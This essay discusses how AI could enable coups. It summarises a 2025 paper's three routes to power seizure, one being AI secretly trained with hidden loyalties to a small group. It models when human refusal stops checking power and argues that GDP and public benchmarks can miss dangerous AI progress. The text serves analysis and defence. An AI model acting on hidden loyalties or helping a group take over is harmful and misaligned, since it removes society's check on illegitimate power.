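Rulers have always needed many people to obey them: soldiers to fight, officials to run the government, and workers to produce the goods that pay for both. These people can refuse, as elite Soviet troops did in August 1991 when they declined to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this check on power. They describe three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve a particular person or group, then wait until the army or government depends on those systems. Or a few people at a company or in a government could keep the most capable systems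 for themselves and use them to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into their opponents' computers.

AI that replaces everybody removes the need for human cooperation. What happens when it replaces only some people depends on how many refusals an order can survive. Let *a* be the share of the necessary jobs that AI does, *d* the share of the remaining people who refuse, and *m* the share of jobs that can go undone. The order fails if

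*(1 − a) × d > m*

Suppose an order still works with 20% of the jobs undone, and 40% of people would refuse to carry it out. They can stop it only while AI does less than half of the jobs. Even if everyone would refuse, they can no longer stop it once AI does 80% of the jobs. If every job is essential, so that *m* is zero, a single person who refuses can block the order until AI does every job.

The check therefore lasts until the last person is replaced only in the extreme case. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces didn't step in, so a partly automated army could be enough. But the people who are hardest to replace may have unusual power. A general who controls thousands of drones could still depend on the mechanics who repair them.

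AI systems could also provide a new check on power. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train them to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts look for hidden loyalties, and that no small group control all of a country's military AI. A well-tested rule against illegal orders might work better than a soldier's conscience, which is unreliable. But someone with enough access to an AI system might remove the rule from every copy at once, while no one can order every soldier to change their mind.

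There is no direct evidence for such a threshold, because no army or government has come close to replacing its people with AI. The case for it is based on how coups and governments have worked in the past and on the assumption that AI can become capable and obedient enough to replace them.

### Why GDP can miss the change

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that economic growth is a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. He wrote that the most important moment is when people lose most of their ability to change the outcome, which could happen before growth speeds up at all. A group could use AI for research, persuasion or hacking without selling much.

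GDP measures what an economy produces for final use, mostly at market prices, but official statistics generally value research at what it cost. If a laboratory spends $10 billion on a project to gain control of other countries' computer networks, the project adds roughly $10 billion to GDP, or about 0.03% of US output, whether it succeeds or fails.

The atomic bomb shows how far strategic power and output can diverge. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, less than 1% of what the United States produced in 1945. In 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, its output fell by more than a tenth because war production had ended.

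Christiano's general view suggests that GDP should give some warning, since companies that can earn money from weaker AI will usually sell it. OpenAI already earns billions, which supports his view. But a company with a limited supply of chips has to divide them between customers and its own research, and the more valuable the research becomes, the more the company gives up by serving customers. Revenue growth could then slow just as AI research sped up.

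Technical tests can also miss the change if they cover only the products a company sells. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress hadn't sped up. The acceleration became clear only when METR added scores from unreleased Anthropic models.
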